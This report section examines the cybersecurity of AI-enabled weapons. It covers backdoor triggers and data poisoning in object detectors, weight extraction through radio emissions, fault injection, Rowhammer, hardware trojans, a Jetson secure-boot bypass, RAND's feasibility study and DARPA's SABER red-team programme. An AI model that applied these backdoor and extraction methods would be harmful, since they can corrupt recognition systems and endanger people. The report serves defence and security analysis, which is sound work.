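These results are old, and GAO withheld the names of the weapons and the details of the flaws, so readers cannot tell whether any team altered a targeting picture. Programmes may have fixed flaws before the weapons entered service, and some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. But the testers used at most moderately sophisticated methods and did not test every programme, so they probably missed flaws that a well-funded state would find.

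A few months after GAO's review, the Pentagon's test office reported that its mock attackers were finding Pentagon networks harder to breach, but it estimated that defences were not improving faster than opponents' abilities (Edwards, 2019, *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programmes were testing more during development. But of the five programmes whose contracts it examined, three had contracts with no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded them, and a contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies. The Army issued guidance on the problem in 2022. As of May 2026, the Navy and Marine Corps had not issued theirs and expected to finish it by the end of fiscal year 2028.

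Problems with the timing of tests continue. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, notes that the programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines plans to run two key cybersecurity tests after production begins. Pentagon guidance recommended running them during development, when there is more time and money to fix any problems found.

Staff cuts since May 2025 limit how widely and deeply the test office can oversee weapons, according to a June GAO report covered in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office had between 237 and 266 programmes on its list from fiscal 2021 to 2024, before the number fell sharply in a single year. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed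 tests or cancellation. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls but did not identify one that had.

Even before the cuts, the testers were poorly equipped for autonomous weapons. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that they lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to test weapons against artificial intelligence and cyberattacks. The later reports deal mainly with contracts, schedules and staff, so they are weak evidence of whether weapons have become harder to break into since 2017.

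### Hidden triggers in object detectors

An attacker who can influence a detector's training can teach it to respond to a chosen object, known as a trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images, then relabels the objects that carry it or deletes their bounding boxes. The network learns the false association along with its normal task, and researchers call the result a backdoor. Almost any object can serve as a trigger because the attacker creates the weakness, whereas an adversarial pattern has to exploit one already in the model.

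In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used a coffee mug. They assumed the attacker is a model supplier who controls all the training and publishes the finished detector for others to download. They altered 30 per cent of the training data for attacks that give objects a false label, and 70 per cent for attacks that make objects disappear.

The team first showed that older triggers often fail when their position or size changes. In one test, a fixed patch changed labels in 85 per cent of cases when it appeared exactly where it had been during training, but in only about 4 per cent when averaged over positions across the whole image. In a separate test, shrinking a patch from 50 to 10 pixels across reduced its success from 87 per cent to below 10 per cent. An object shrinks that much in the image when the camera moves five times as far away, so hidden triggers, like roof patterns, become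 less effective with distance.

Liu and colleagues therefore photographed the mug from many angles and inserted it into the training images at different sizes and positions. They report that the trigger then worked much better across the image. They tested it on photographs with the trigger added by computer, so the results do not show how well a real mug would work in front of a moving camera.

A buyer would struggle to notice that such a model had been tampered with. The older patch attack lowered the detector's average precision on ordinary images only from 72.2 to 70.5 per cent, and a buyer who has never seen the clean version has nothing to compare the lower figure with.

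In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) also assumed an attacker who controls the training, but compared their attack with earlier ones that alter only the data. They used a small blue square as the trigger, altered half of the training images, and changed the training program to penalise the detector for recognising a marked object correctly. Three detectors then missed 97 to 98 per cent of marked objects. The earlier attacks made two of these detectors miss 29 to 62 per cent, and the third miss up to 98 per cent.

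The team's most realistic test also relied on an existing collection of photographs of real traffic signs carrying physical triggers. The table gives the results for YOLOv5, an older model from the same family as the detector in Scaleout's drone. The data-only rows cover several earlier attacks.

| Effect on marked signs | Attacker controls | Edited images | Real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign disappears | Data only | 54–65% | 36–51% |
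| Sign disappears | Data and training | 93% | 66% |
| Sign gets the attacker's label | Data only | 66–97% | 74–82% |
| Sign gets the attacker's label | Data and training | 92% | 68% |

On this detector, altering the training data alone worked better for producing a false label than for hiding an object. If that carries over to weapons, someone who can only tamper with training images has a better chance of drawing fire onto the wrong object than of protecting a truck. On two other detectors, however, the correct label sometimes appeared alongside the false one even after the team had altered every suitable training image. A weapon with such a detector could still recognize the real target.

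### Who could alter that much data

A dishonest supplier could alter the shares of data used in these experiments more easily than an outsider who slips pictures into a collection. Liu and colleagues trained on about 118,000 images, so 30 per cent is about 35,000. An army may have far fewer pictures of a rare radar vehicle. If it has 1,000, the same share is 300 pictures.

Shared training, like that of Scaleout's ground stations, gives an intruder another route. If 20 battalions contribute equally, one compromised station supplies 5 per cent of the combined update. But the station sends changes to the weights, not pictures, so the intruder also controls the training that produces those changes, as Dunnett's team did. Neither experiment tested how much of a trigger would survive after the system combined these changes with those from the other 19 battalions.

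An enemy could in principle contribute training pictures without breaking into anything, by parking marked vehicles where drones will film them. The attack could still work even if the army labelled these images correctly. *CIS-BA* (2025) reviews earlier attacks that leave every label correct, as well as one that used a T-shirt as a physical trigger. Dunnett and colleagues tried an attack with correct labels, and 32 to 38 per cent of marked objects went undetected. Varying the trigger's size raised this to between 55 and 80 per cent, but one detector's average precision on ordinary images fell from 50 to 38 per cent, a drop that an acceptance test might reveal.

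When Dunnett's team retrained its altered detectors on 50 or 100 clean images of traffic signs, in most cases the detectors still missed more than 40 per cent of signs marked with the trigger. A military customer with thousands of trusted images might do better, but the experiment did not test this. The team knew of no published method for removing triggers that was designed for object detectors and worked on all types of them.

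### A weapon without a radio link

If a drone flies without a link, nobody can send it a false detection in another drone's name or replace its model in the air. An attack could still enter before takeoff, when somebody loads the mission or installs updates, or through the outside data used to train the detector. GAO notes that USB devices and compact discs can carry an attack into a system with no internet connection. *Weaponssecurity Comply or Explain* (van de Pol, 2021) adds maintenance ports to the list.

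A weapon that transmits nothing may still have radio or radar receivers, which GAO counts among the less obvious ways into a weapon because software has to process whatever they pick up. Unlike spoofing, an attack through a receiver would use the incoming data to exploit a programming error and run commands. GAO does not describe a test in which anyone entered a weapon this way.

Cutting the link also creates risks for the defender. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard asks how operators would know that a weapon out of contact was still working correctly. They might be unable to repair a newly discovered flaw, recall the weapon or shut it down. This matters most for weapons that stay deployed for a long time. Scaleout's test strike took less than 320 seconds, which leaves little time to find and repair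 a flaw even with a link.

A report by Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, makes the strongest case for optimism. It argues that weapons offer attackers few points of access because they have limited connections and use "atypical technologies" (quoted in Olejnik, *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*). An intruder cannot easily practise on a system that is not for sale and runs unfamiliar software.

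The American tests partly support the first part of this argument. One weapon kept out remote users, but not insiders or unauthorised people with physical access. The second part fits older, purpose-built weapons better than small drones. Many of the American weapons relied on commercial or open-source software, and Scaleout uses a well-known detector family on an Nvidia board that anyone can buy. Olejnik accepts that access is difficult but thinks the weapons almost certainly contain serious flaws, and that tampering in the supply chain remains possible. He cites a US Defense Science Board report that mentions unconfirmed, unsuccessful attempts to insert malicious parts into critical weapons.

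### Signed updates, authenticated messages and data records

Signing protects an update on its way from the manufacturer to the weapon. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the update file and signs it with a secret key. The weapon checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the fingerprint again and rejects the file if anything has changed. This prevents an intruder at the ground station from replacing the approved model or altering it.

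A signature proves where a file came from but doesn't prove that it is safe. A manufacturer that builds on a model from a supplier like the one in Liu's experiment will sign the hidden trigger along with everything else. A stolen key makes any file look genuine. An old update with a known flaw also still has a valid signature, so the weapon must block a return to earlier versions. The check depends on the processor that performs it, so an altered chip could defeat it. Operators also have to be able to write new mission files, and if the ground station signs them, an intruder who controls the station can sign a false search area.

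Message authentication similarly protects traffic between programs or drones. Sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender uses it to compute a short code from each message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. A counter in each message lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an intruder has recorded and sent again. Encryption alone hides the content but does not always reveal that someone has changed it.

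Authentication would block the false radar vehicle from the earlier example if the intruder had no key. It would not help if the intruder controlled the detector program, which has a key and would send false detections with valid codes. A printed pattern that fools the detector also gets through, because the detector sends its mistaken result with a valid code. If a whole swarm shares one key, someone who captures one drone may be able to impersonate all the others. Authentication also cannot stop a jammer from blocking the messages.

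Data provenance is a record of who took each training picture, who labelled it, whether anyone has changed it since and which models were trained on it. It can expose pictures from an unknown source. If a contributor later turns out to be compromised, the manufacturer can remove that contributor's pictures and train again. But the record cannot show that a trusted contributor was honest. Nor can it expose a picture of a vehicle that the enemy marked and parked to be photographed, because the picture's history is genuine. The record is also incomplete if the manufacturer started from a downloaded model whose training data nobody documented.

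A known security flaw can take a long time to fix. Officials in one American programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months because a change in one part of a weapon can disturb another. Some deployed weapons have to return to particular places to receive fixes.

Until then, every weapon of the type may carry the same flaw. According to Vignard, using the same code everywhere repeats each vulnerability across the arsenal, but using different code makes it harder to ensure that the weapons work together.

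## Experiments with the processor in hand

Hardware access lets an attacker read the recognition model out of a weapon, change what the processor computes, or plant an alteration that takes effect later. Reading out the model helps mainly with remote attacks on other weapons that carry the same model, so the attacker can keep the captured unit or take it apart. The other two are useful only if the weapon goes back into service without its owner noticing the tampering.

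The public experiments used commercial boards and car computers rather than weapons, but some of that hardware is very close to what weapons use. The drone in the Swedish live strike carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a board that researchers have tested for leaks and faults.

### Copying the model

A trained model is stored as a file, so the simplest way to get it is to copy it. If the owner hasn't encrypted the drive, an attacker can connect it to another computer and read it. An attacker can also copy the file through a debug port, which engineers use to inspect and reprogram a board, if the manufacturer left it active. Neither method takes much skill, and investigators have found unencrypted Jetson modules in recovered weapons.

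Encryption at rest keeps the data on the drive scrambled while the power is off. But no one can enter a password on a drone in flight, so the weapon has to unlock the drive by itself at start-up, and the means of obtaining the key must be on board. Secure boot protects this step by having each program in the start-up sequence check the manufacturer's signature on the next one before running it. This should prevent an attacker's program from running and obtaining the key.

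ONEKEY's *Security Advisory Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux* describes how this protection failed. With the board in hand, the security company's researchers exploited a flaw in a start-up script that Nvidia had signed. They took control early in the start-up sequence and recovered the key to the encrypted drive. Every signature was valid because the flaw was in Nvidia's own code. ONEKEY considers the overall design sound, and Nvidia has corrected the script.

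*CVE-2026-24154*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, appears to describe the same flaw. *CVE-2026-24148*, in the same database, covers a separate problem, an insecure default setting on Jetson boards that could expose encrypted data. heise online's *AI platforms* reports another weakness in the boards' recovery mode that lets someone with physical access run malicious code. Nvidia has released updates for that weakness too.

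A software update helps only the boards that receive it. A captured drone keeps whatever software it had when it crashed, so its captor can wait until somebody publishes a flaw in it.

### Recovering weights from radio emissions

Even if the drive stays locked, the processor has to work with the decrypted weights. As it does, its wiring gives off faint radio emissions that vary with the numbers it is handling. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used these emissions to recover weights from two Jetson boards. Earlier teams had done this only on simpler processors.

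A neural network computes each output as a long sum, multiplying one input at a time by a weight and adding the product to a running total. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, calculate the resulting total and predict how strongly the chip should radiate at that moment. One measurement is far too noisy to test the guess, but over hundreds of thousands or millions of runs with different inputs, the correct guess matches the measurements better than the others. The attacker then uses that weight to work out the next one.

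| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Time to record emissions | 10 days | 1 day |
| Recordings needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Layers reached | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The team needed laboratory measuring equipment, the network's structure and an identical board to practise on. They also had to open the device and remove its heatsink. The target network, a version of the image classifier EfficientNet, has millions of parameters, so they recovered less than one per cent of it. That is not enough to compute a white-box pattern, because the gradient depends on the weights in every layer.

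After the recording, the analysis took about six minutes for each 16-bit weight. At that rate, a detector with three million weights, like the one in Scaleout's drone, would take one computer 34 years or a thousand computers less than two weeks. The 8-bit format is harder to attack beyond the first layer because the processor combines four weights in a single step in those later layers. The attacker has to guess all four together, which raises the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Horvath and colleagues considered a full extraction beyond their own means but feasible for a well-funded company or state.

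*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such leaks, concludes from this work that even closed commercial platforms are vulnerable.

Nvidia responded to the findings by advising users to prevent physical access, which an army cannot do for a drone that has crashed behind enemy lines. Shielding or added noise can weaken the signal. The software can also shuffle the order of the multiplications or mix random numbers into them, but this slows the calculation, and Scaleout's drone has only 30 milliseconds to process each frame.

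### The Tesla Autopilot glitch

A team from the Technical University of Berlin gained unrestricted control of Tesla's Autopilot computer with much cheaper tools. *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the Chaos Computer Club's summary of a 2023 talk, describes how the team used voltage glitching, a very short drop in a processor's supply voltage that can make it skip an instruction or get a security check wrong. Notebookcheck reports that the work took three students, about 600 euros' worth of tools and specialised knowledge.

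The team could extract any code and user data from the computer, presumably including its recognition models. They also obtained the key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. If a weapon identified itself to a ground station in the same way, its captor could impersonate it until the owner blocked the key. Because each computer has its own key, the theft would not expose the rest of the fleet.

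Kuehnapfel reports in *Glitching AP4* that mostly the same attack worked on Tesla's next Autopilot computer, and that Tesla had added no new countermeasures, although the team had to remove more components from the board. On the one chip tested, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. The attempts ran automatically, and one succeeded roughly every six seconds. A low success rate therefore does little to protect a device that its captor can restart as often as necessary.

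### How few bits it takes

A single flipped bit rarely matters in a network with 8-bit weights, but a few well-chosen ones can ruin it. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes a program that finds them. It uses the gradient to estimate which bit in each layer would do the most harm, tries flipping each one, keeps the most harmful flip, and then searches again.

Researchers tested the attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier whose weights fill about 93 million bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits reduced its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, which is no better than random guessing. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced it by less than one per cent. Storing weights less precisely gave no consistent protection. Four smaller networks failed after 6 to 31 flips with 8-bit weights, and after 7 to 50 with 4-bit weights.

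The search is white-box, and Rakin and colleagues changed the bits in software rather than in a memory chip. In real memory, only certain cells are weak enough to flip, and those often flip in only one direction. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore limited the search to bits that could be flipped in a particular computer's memory.

### Disturbing the chip directly

An attacker who has the device can disturb its chip with a laser, an irregular clock signal, a voltage drop or an electromagnetic pulse. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) points out that there are simpler ways to make a system stop responding, such as cutting its power. Fault injection is therefore worth the trouble only if the weapon still appears to work.

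In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) aimed single electromagnetic pulses at a small Intel processor for image recognition. At the processor's most sensitive spots, 18 to 31 per cent of the pulses reduced a classifier's accuracy to below 5 per cent. Accuracy stayed that low until somebody reloaded the model, and the software running the classifier reported no error. Other pulses had no effect, caused a slight loss of accuracy or made the device hang.

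Pulses also ruined the model while the processor was idle after loading it, so a check at loading time would not have detected the damage. Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly giving the device a reference image with a known answer. This should reveal a collapse in accuracy, but it could miss a fault that affects only one type of vehicle.

In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) applied pulses to a Jetson Orin Nano while it controlled a small robot arm. The arm's model receives camera images and a written task, and returns a short series of movements. A pulse during this calculation affected only one series. Most pulses changed nothing, changed the movement slightly or produced invalid numbers, which a simple check can catch. A few made the arm swing several joints through most of their range, and in one filmed case it lunged toward a hand reaching into the workspace. The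 arm returned to normal within about two seconds.

Faults during loading lasted longer. The team pulsed the computer during 163 loads of the model, and about 27 of them ended with corrupted weights. Of these, 16 produced invalid numbers, two had little effect, and nine made the model output erratic movements until somebody reloaded it.

These tests produced useless or erratic output rather than a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. A chosen answer is harder to obtain but possible. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) cites a team that made a reprogrammable chip output a particular label by disturbing the final step, which picks the class with the highest score.

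Timing limits what such faults could do to a weapon. The copy of the model in working memory disappears when the power goes off, so a pulse in a depot would have no effect on a flight weeks later unless it also damaged the stored file. The attacker would have to act between start-up and launch, when the weapon's crew is likely to be nearby.

### Faults caused by software

With Rowhammer, a program can flip bits in memory without anyone touching the machine. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this to the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large neural networks. They found eight bits that would flip in the parts of an Nvidia A6000's memory they tested.

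The team then arranged for another user's model to occupy the memory around a weak bit. One flip in each of five image classifiers reduced accuracy from between 57 and 80 per cent to 0.12 per cent or less. This worked with two of the four bits they tried, both in the exponent of a 16-bit weight. The other two were in the fraction and made almost no difference. Two other Nvidia GPUs, one for servers and one for laptops, showed no flips.

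Lin and colleagues recommended error-correcting memory, which slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. It stores enough extra bits with each small block of data to repair one flipped bit or detect two, but three flips can go unnoticed or lead to a wrong repair. This defence worked while flips were rare. Three later attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, caused more flips, and the attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused far more.

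| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte on an A6000 |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

With error correction switched on, GPUThor still caused about one unrepairable error per hour on the A6000, and each one crashed the GPU. GPUThor also used such errors to take full control of the host computer. It caused no bit flips on the newer GPUs tested, or on those with other types of memory.

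A weapon's own computer is much less exposed than a shared server. On a server, the attacker can be an ordinary customer running programs on the same GPU as the victim. A drone's computer has no other customers, so an attacker would first have to get a program onto it. That program might be able to insert false detections directly, and the attacker would need Rowhammer only if it lacked the permissions to do so. These attacks worked on graphics memory in workstation cards, whereas Jetson boards use a low-power type also found in phones. However, researchers have flipped bits in phone memory, so this difference does not guarantee protection.

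The servers that train a weapon's model are more exposed, particularly if the manufacturer rents them. A flipped bit there could end up in the model file before anyone signs it. But damage as severe as that in the GPUHammer experiment would be obvious in the first acceptance test.

### Chips with hidden circuits

A hardware trojan is a circuit secretly added to a chip, where it stays inactive until a trigger sets it off. *FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrates one for neural networks. FINN is a tool that converts a trained network into a circuit for a reprogrammable chip. The attacker inserts the trojan during this conversion, which leaves the developers' approved model and weights unchanged, so the model file would still pass a signature check.

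When its counter reaches a set value, the trojan can raise, lower or swap the network's final scores, either at intervals or permanently. The checks in the design process did not detect it. On a real circuit board, it reduced accuracy as intended while the chip ran at almost its normal speed.

A trojan triggered by a counter can stay inactive throughout an acceptance test. An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, so a trojan set to activate after more frames than that would not be detected in an hour-long test by its effects. But the counter does not depend on what the images show, so this trojan could spoil a weapon's aim without protecting any particular vehicle. Protecting a particular vehicle would require a trigger in the image, which *FINN-Tro* leaves to future work. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) deals with such triggers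 in spiking networks, a less common kind that computes with brief pulses.

There is little public evidence of altered chips in weapons. The suspected attempts that Olejnik mentions come from a report by the Defense Science Board (2017), which advises the Pentagon. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the board's task force said only that the incidents "may have been unsuccessful attacks", and could not say whether such activity was widespread. The task force finished gathering information in May 2016, so its findings do not cover later years.

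Counterfeit parts, by contrast, are known to have entered the supply chain. Counterfeiters usually want money rather than control of a weapon, but their success shows that unapproved parts can get through. The board also warned that a skilful insertion cannot be detected until it acts, and may then look like a design flaw. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) calls microelectronics in US Air Force weapons an obvious target, especially if programme documents identify them as critical. A spy could use such documents to choose which parts to alter.

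### Protecting a device that may be captured

Jetson boards encrypt their working memory by default, but they don't check whether the data have changed, so faults can still occur. If a pulse disturbs an encrypted block, the board decrypts it into at least 16 bytes of random data and keeps running. The encryption stops an attacker from flipping one chosen bit, but it can make the damage larger. In the robot-arm experiments, weights smaller than 0.05 turned into values such as −24,768.

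Error-correcting memory would catch some of these faults, but small devices often lack it, and a strong pulse can flip more bits in one block than the memory can repair. Horvath and colleagues recommend in *FATCAT* that the device also compute a fingerprint of the weights at regular intervals and compare it with a trusted copy. Checking before every calculation would take too long for a large model. A detector with three million 8-bit weights occupies only about three megabytes, so checking it every second or so should be feasible.

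A device with tamper response erases its keys or restarts when a sensor detects interference. The same team recommends sensors for electromagnetic pulses and shielding around the memory connections, but did not test either. Erasing the keys would suit a crashed drone because its captor couldn't decrypt the drive, but the drone would need enough battery power left to do it. In flight, the same response could disable the weapon, so designers have to make sure a rough launch or nearby jamming doesn't trigger it.

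None of these measures would find a trojan that was in the chip from the start. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) notes that trojans can enter a chip because manufacturers often buy parts of the design from other companies and use design software from several suppliers. The paper uses a neural network to search chip designs for trojans, and criticises earlier studies for covering too few kinds of hardware. Other researchers look for trojans in finished chips by measuring the chips' emissions or heat.

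A buyer can also run the same images through the finished chip and through the original model on a trusted computer, and compare the results. This would expose a trojan like the one in *FINN-Tro* once its counter ran out, but the buyer cannot know how long that would take.

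## Military assessments of attacks outside the laboratory

An attack that works in a laboratory may be too difficult for an enemy to carry out in the field. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that works extensively for the Pentagon, published a study of this problem in 2022. In March 2025, DARPA invited bids for a programme of field tests.

### What RAND's attacker needed to know

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which American forces search for one valuable enemy object. Software examines camera and radar images and intercepted radio traffic, and a person checks every detection. The enemy tries to hide the object from the software.

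The RAND team studied only attacks that hide things and left decoys for later work. It also left out attacks through networks, partly because an enemy who had broken into an American network could do more damage there than by altering a few pixels.

To find out how much an attacker needs to know, the team trained a small classifier on a public collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and it labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The team then altered the pictures digitally, simulating five attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Attackers without the classifier's weights had to use a substitute classifier to work out their alterations.

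| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent, so even the attacker who knew nothing made the classifier nearly useless. The experiment gives little support to one of RAND's reasons for calling such attacks impractical, which is that they require a lot of knowledge. Lacking that knowledge mainly meant extra work, because someone had to collect and label pictures for the substitute model. The result may not carry over to weapons. The team suspected that any two models trained on such similar pictures would be alike, and Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred far less in stricter tests.

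The experiment also provides evidence against one defence, in which an army divides its training pictures among several models and keeps the spares hidden in case an enemy steals the one in use. When the team trained three models this way, each learned from only a third of the pictures, and accuracy under the no-knowledge attack fell from 18 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent.

### Why RAND judged the patterns impractical

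RAND's better evidence is about where an attacker must place the pattern and how large it must be. It comes from a test on a Jeep, apparently the same one that Hartnett and colleagues described separately. The team had full knowledge of the detectors, but with the camera about 30 metres up, the printed patterns only made the software detect the Jeep as two objects, which is far from hiding it. From higher up, the patterns had no effect because the camera could not resolve them.

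If the camera lens stays the same, a pattern has to grow in proportion to its distance from the camera. If a sheet 1.2 metres wide stops working at 30 metres, a sheet that works at 400 metres must be about 16 metres wide. The RAND team estimated that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at the distances at which surveillance aircraft operate. No vehicle could carry a pattern that large, and the enemy would still have no control over the aircraft's viewing angle.

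The team added that a pattern with a 99 per cent success rate would fail in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds of video, which it considered enough to track a vehicle. The calculation assumes that the pattern's failures are independent from frame to frame, so the real gaps between detections could be much longer.

These arguments apply better to a surveillance aircraft than to a small attack drone, which flies right up to its target. The drone may also have only one camera and nobody to check what it detects. At Scaleout's speed of 20 metres per second, the drone covers 66 metres in 3.3 seconds.

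RAND also argued that simpler tricks are often cheaper and work as well or better. In one test, a computed attack on voice recognition reduced the share of correctly identified speakers from 82 to 70 per cent, while lowering the recordings' sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The computed attack was designed to fool transcription software, so the comparison is a little unfair. In simulated radar images, a metal reflector about 30 centimetres wide on each vehicle cut a detector's average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the detector on such images restored its precision to 56 per cent. Bright reflectors also draw a human analyst's attention to the vehicles.

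The team expected an army that discovered an attack to retrain its model and send out the update within days or weeks, but acknowledged that attacks that hide objects are hard to discover. It recommended combining several types of sensor, though not by simple majority vote. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, two of its three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly.

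The team managed to reproduce many published attacks but not all of them, and suspected that some papers had reported only their best examples.

### SABER's eight points of attack

DARPA's SABER program covers much of what RAND left out. In its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA asks companies to help build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

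DARPA's SABER programme starts from the premise that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" (DARPA, *SABER* web page). *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) explains that researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings.

Nathaniel Bastian, then the programme's manager, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. In a presentation to prospective bidders, Bastian (2025) listed eight places where an enemy could interfere with a drone that recognises targets.

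| | What the enemy does | Nearest kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alters the surroundings so that the sensors collect misleading training data | Scene |
| 2 | Manipulates the sensors directly | Signal |
| 3 | Corrupts the feed from the sensors to the stored data | Signal or network |
| 4 | Enters the database and poisons the training data | Network |
| 5 | Manipulates the model itself | Network or hardware-access |
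| 6 | Degrades the data feed to the model in use | Signal or network |
| 7 | Probes the system to extract the model or reconstruct its training data | Network or hardware-access |
| 8 | Places an adversarial pattern or a backdoor trigger in the scene | Scene |

Probing can make the other attacks stronger, though it does no damage by itself. Bastian says nobody had yet combined physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare, the four means SABER uses. An intruder might copy the weights from a server, compute a pattern from them, print it on glare-resistant material and put it where the drone will fly. Another might poison the training data so that the model fails in one kind of terrain but still performs well on the test range. DARPA calls such a sequence an "AI kill chain".

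SABER's red team has to attack through the AI. It may break into a vehicle's computer and alter the vehicle's steering by changing the model's weights, but it may not take over the steering directly. SABER therefore cannot test RAND's claim that other methods are often cheaper, at least where those methods bypass the AI. The programme also excludes generative models, so its results would have little bearing on a system like Scout AI's.

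### Two exercises and four levels of knowledge

The first exercise uses a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. It probably uses cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. The red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed. The exercise tests perception for driving, since the vehicle does not choose targets.

The second exercise uses something closer to an autonomous weapon, a rotary-wing drone that has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission even if electronic warfare cuts its link to the operator. The drone has an ordinary camera and possibly a thermal one, and the red team tries to make the mission fail. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) for bidders, DARPA mentions a human "on-the-loop", so a person may be able to intervene while the link still works.

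Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which provides a baseline for the other three. The defenders run a system for retraining their models, so the red team can try to poison the training data, but DARPA does not guarantee that the defenders will train on the poisoned data.

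DARPA plans to test four levels of attacker knowledge but does not define them: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. When a bidder asked about "no box" as the fourth level, DARPA answered with "hidden-box", which suggests that an attacker at this level cannot query the system at all.

The call for bids says that the red team will receive no passwords, weights or pre-installed backdoors, while the answers to bidders say that DARPA will supply different amounts of information to measure the effect. Both could be true if the organisers vary what they reveal between runs. Whether the team received the weights or had to steal them matters a great deal for a white-box attack, because theft takes time and money, and DARPA counts both in the score.

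### How the score works

DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the defended system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost. DARPA scales T and C to between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c add to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in the exercise. A strong, quick and cheap attack makes all three terms small, which gives a high score.

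Suppose a vehicle averages 10 metres per second without an attack, and the weights are a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and c = 0.25. The red team puts painted boards beside the route, and the vehicle slows to 6 metres per second, so P = 0.6. The boards are quick and cheap to make, with T = 0.2 and C = 0.1. The score is

R = 1 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 1 / 0.375 ≈ 2.7

The team then tries a more ambitious attack, breaking into a server to copy the weights before designing the boards. The vehicle slows to 3 metres per second, so P = 0.3, but now T = 0.8 and C = 0.6. The score is 1 / (0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 2.0, lower than the score for the simple boards, even though the break-in did more damage. If DARPA cared mainly about damage and chose a = 0.8 and b = c = 0.1, the order would reverse, and the simple boards would score about 2.0 and the break-in about 2.6.

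The formula also gives a positive score when there is no attack. P is then 1 and both T and C are 0, so R = 1/a. Under the first set of weights, R is 2.0, the same score the break-in received after slowing the vehicle by 70 per cent. An attack scores higher than no attack only if it lowers the damage term by more than the time and cost terms add.

DARPA wants R to rise 10, 20 and then 40 per cent above the baseline in the three later experiments. A red team might achieve some of that increase by preparing the same attack faster, without slowing the vehicle any further. Publishing R without P would therefore reveal little about a weapon's vulnerability.

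For the drone, the call for bids defines P as the mission success rate under attack divided by the success rate without an attack. Bastian's slides put the failure rate in the numerator instead, which makes less sense because it would give a successful attack a worse score.

### What the exercises could settle

No results from either exercise were public by early December 2026. DARPA had expected to start the programme in November 2025, but BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract dates from 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's award notice (2026). HigherGov lists a Lockheed Martin contract from the same month, worth up to $4.7 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

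If the 24-month schedule began in February 2026, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Some ground experiments may therefore have taken place already. Much of the work is secret and participants need DARPA's approval to publish, so the lack of published results is not evidence that the attacks failed.

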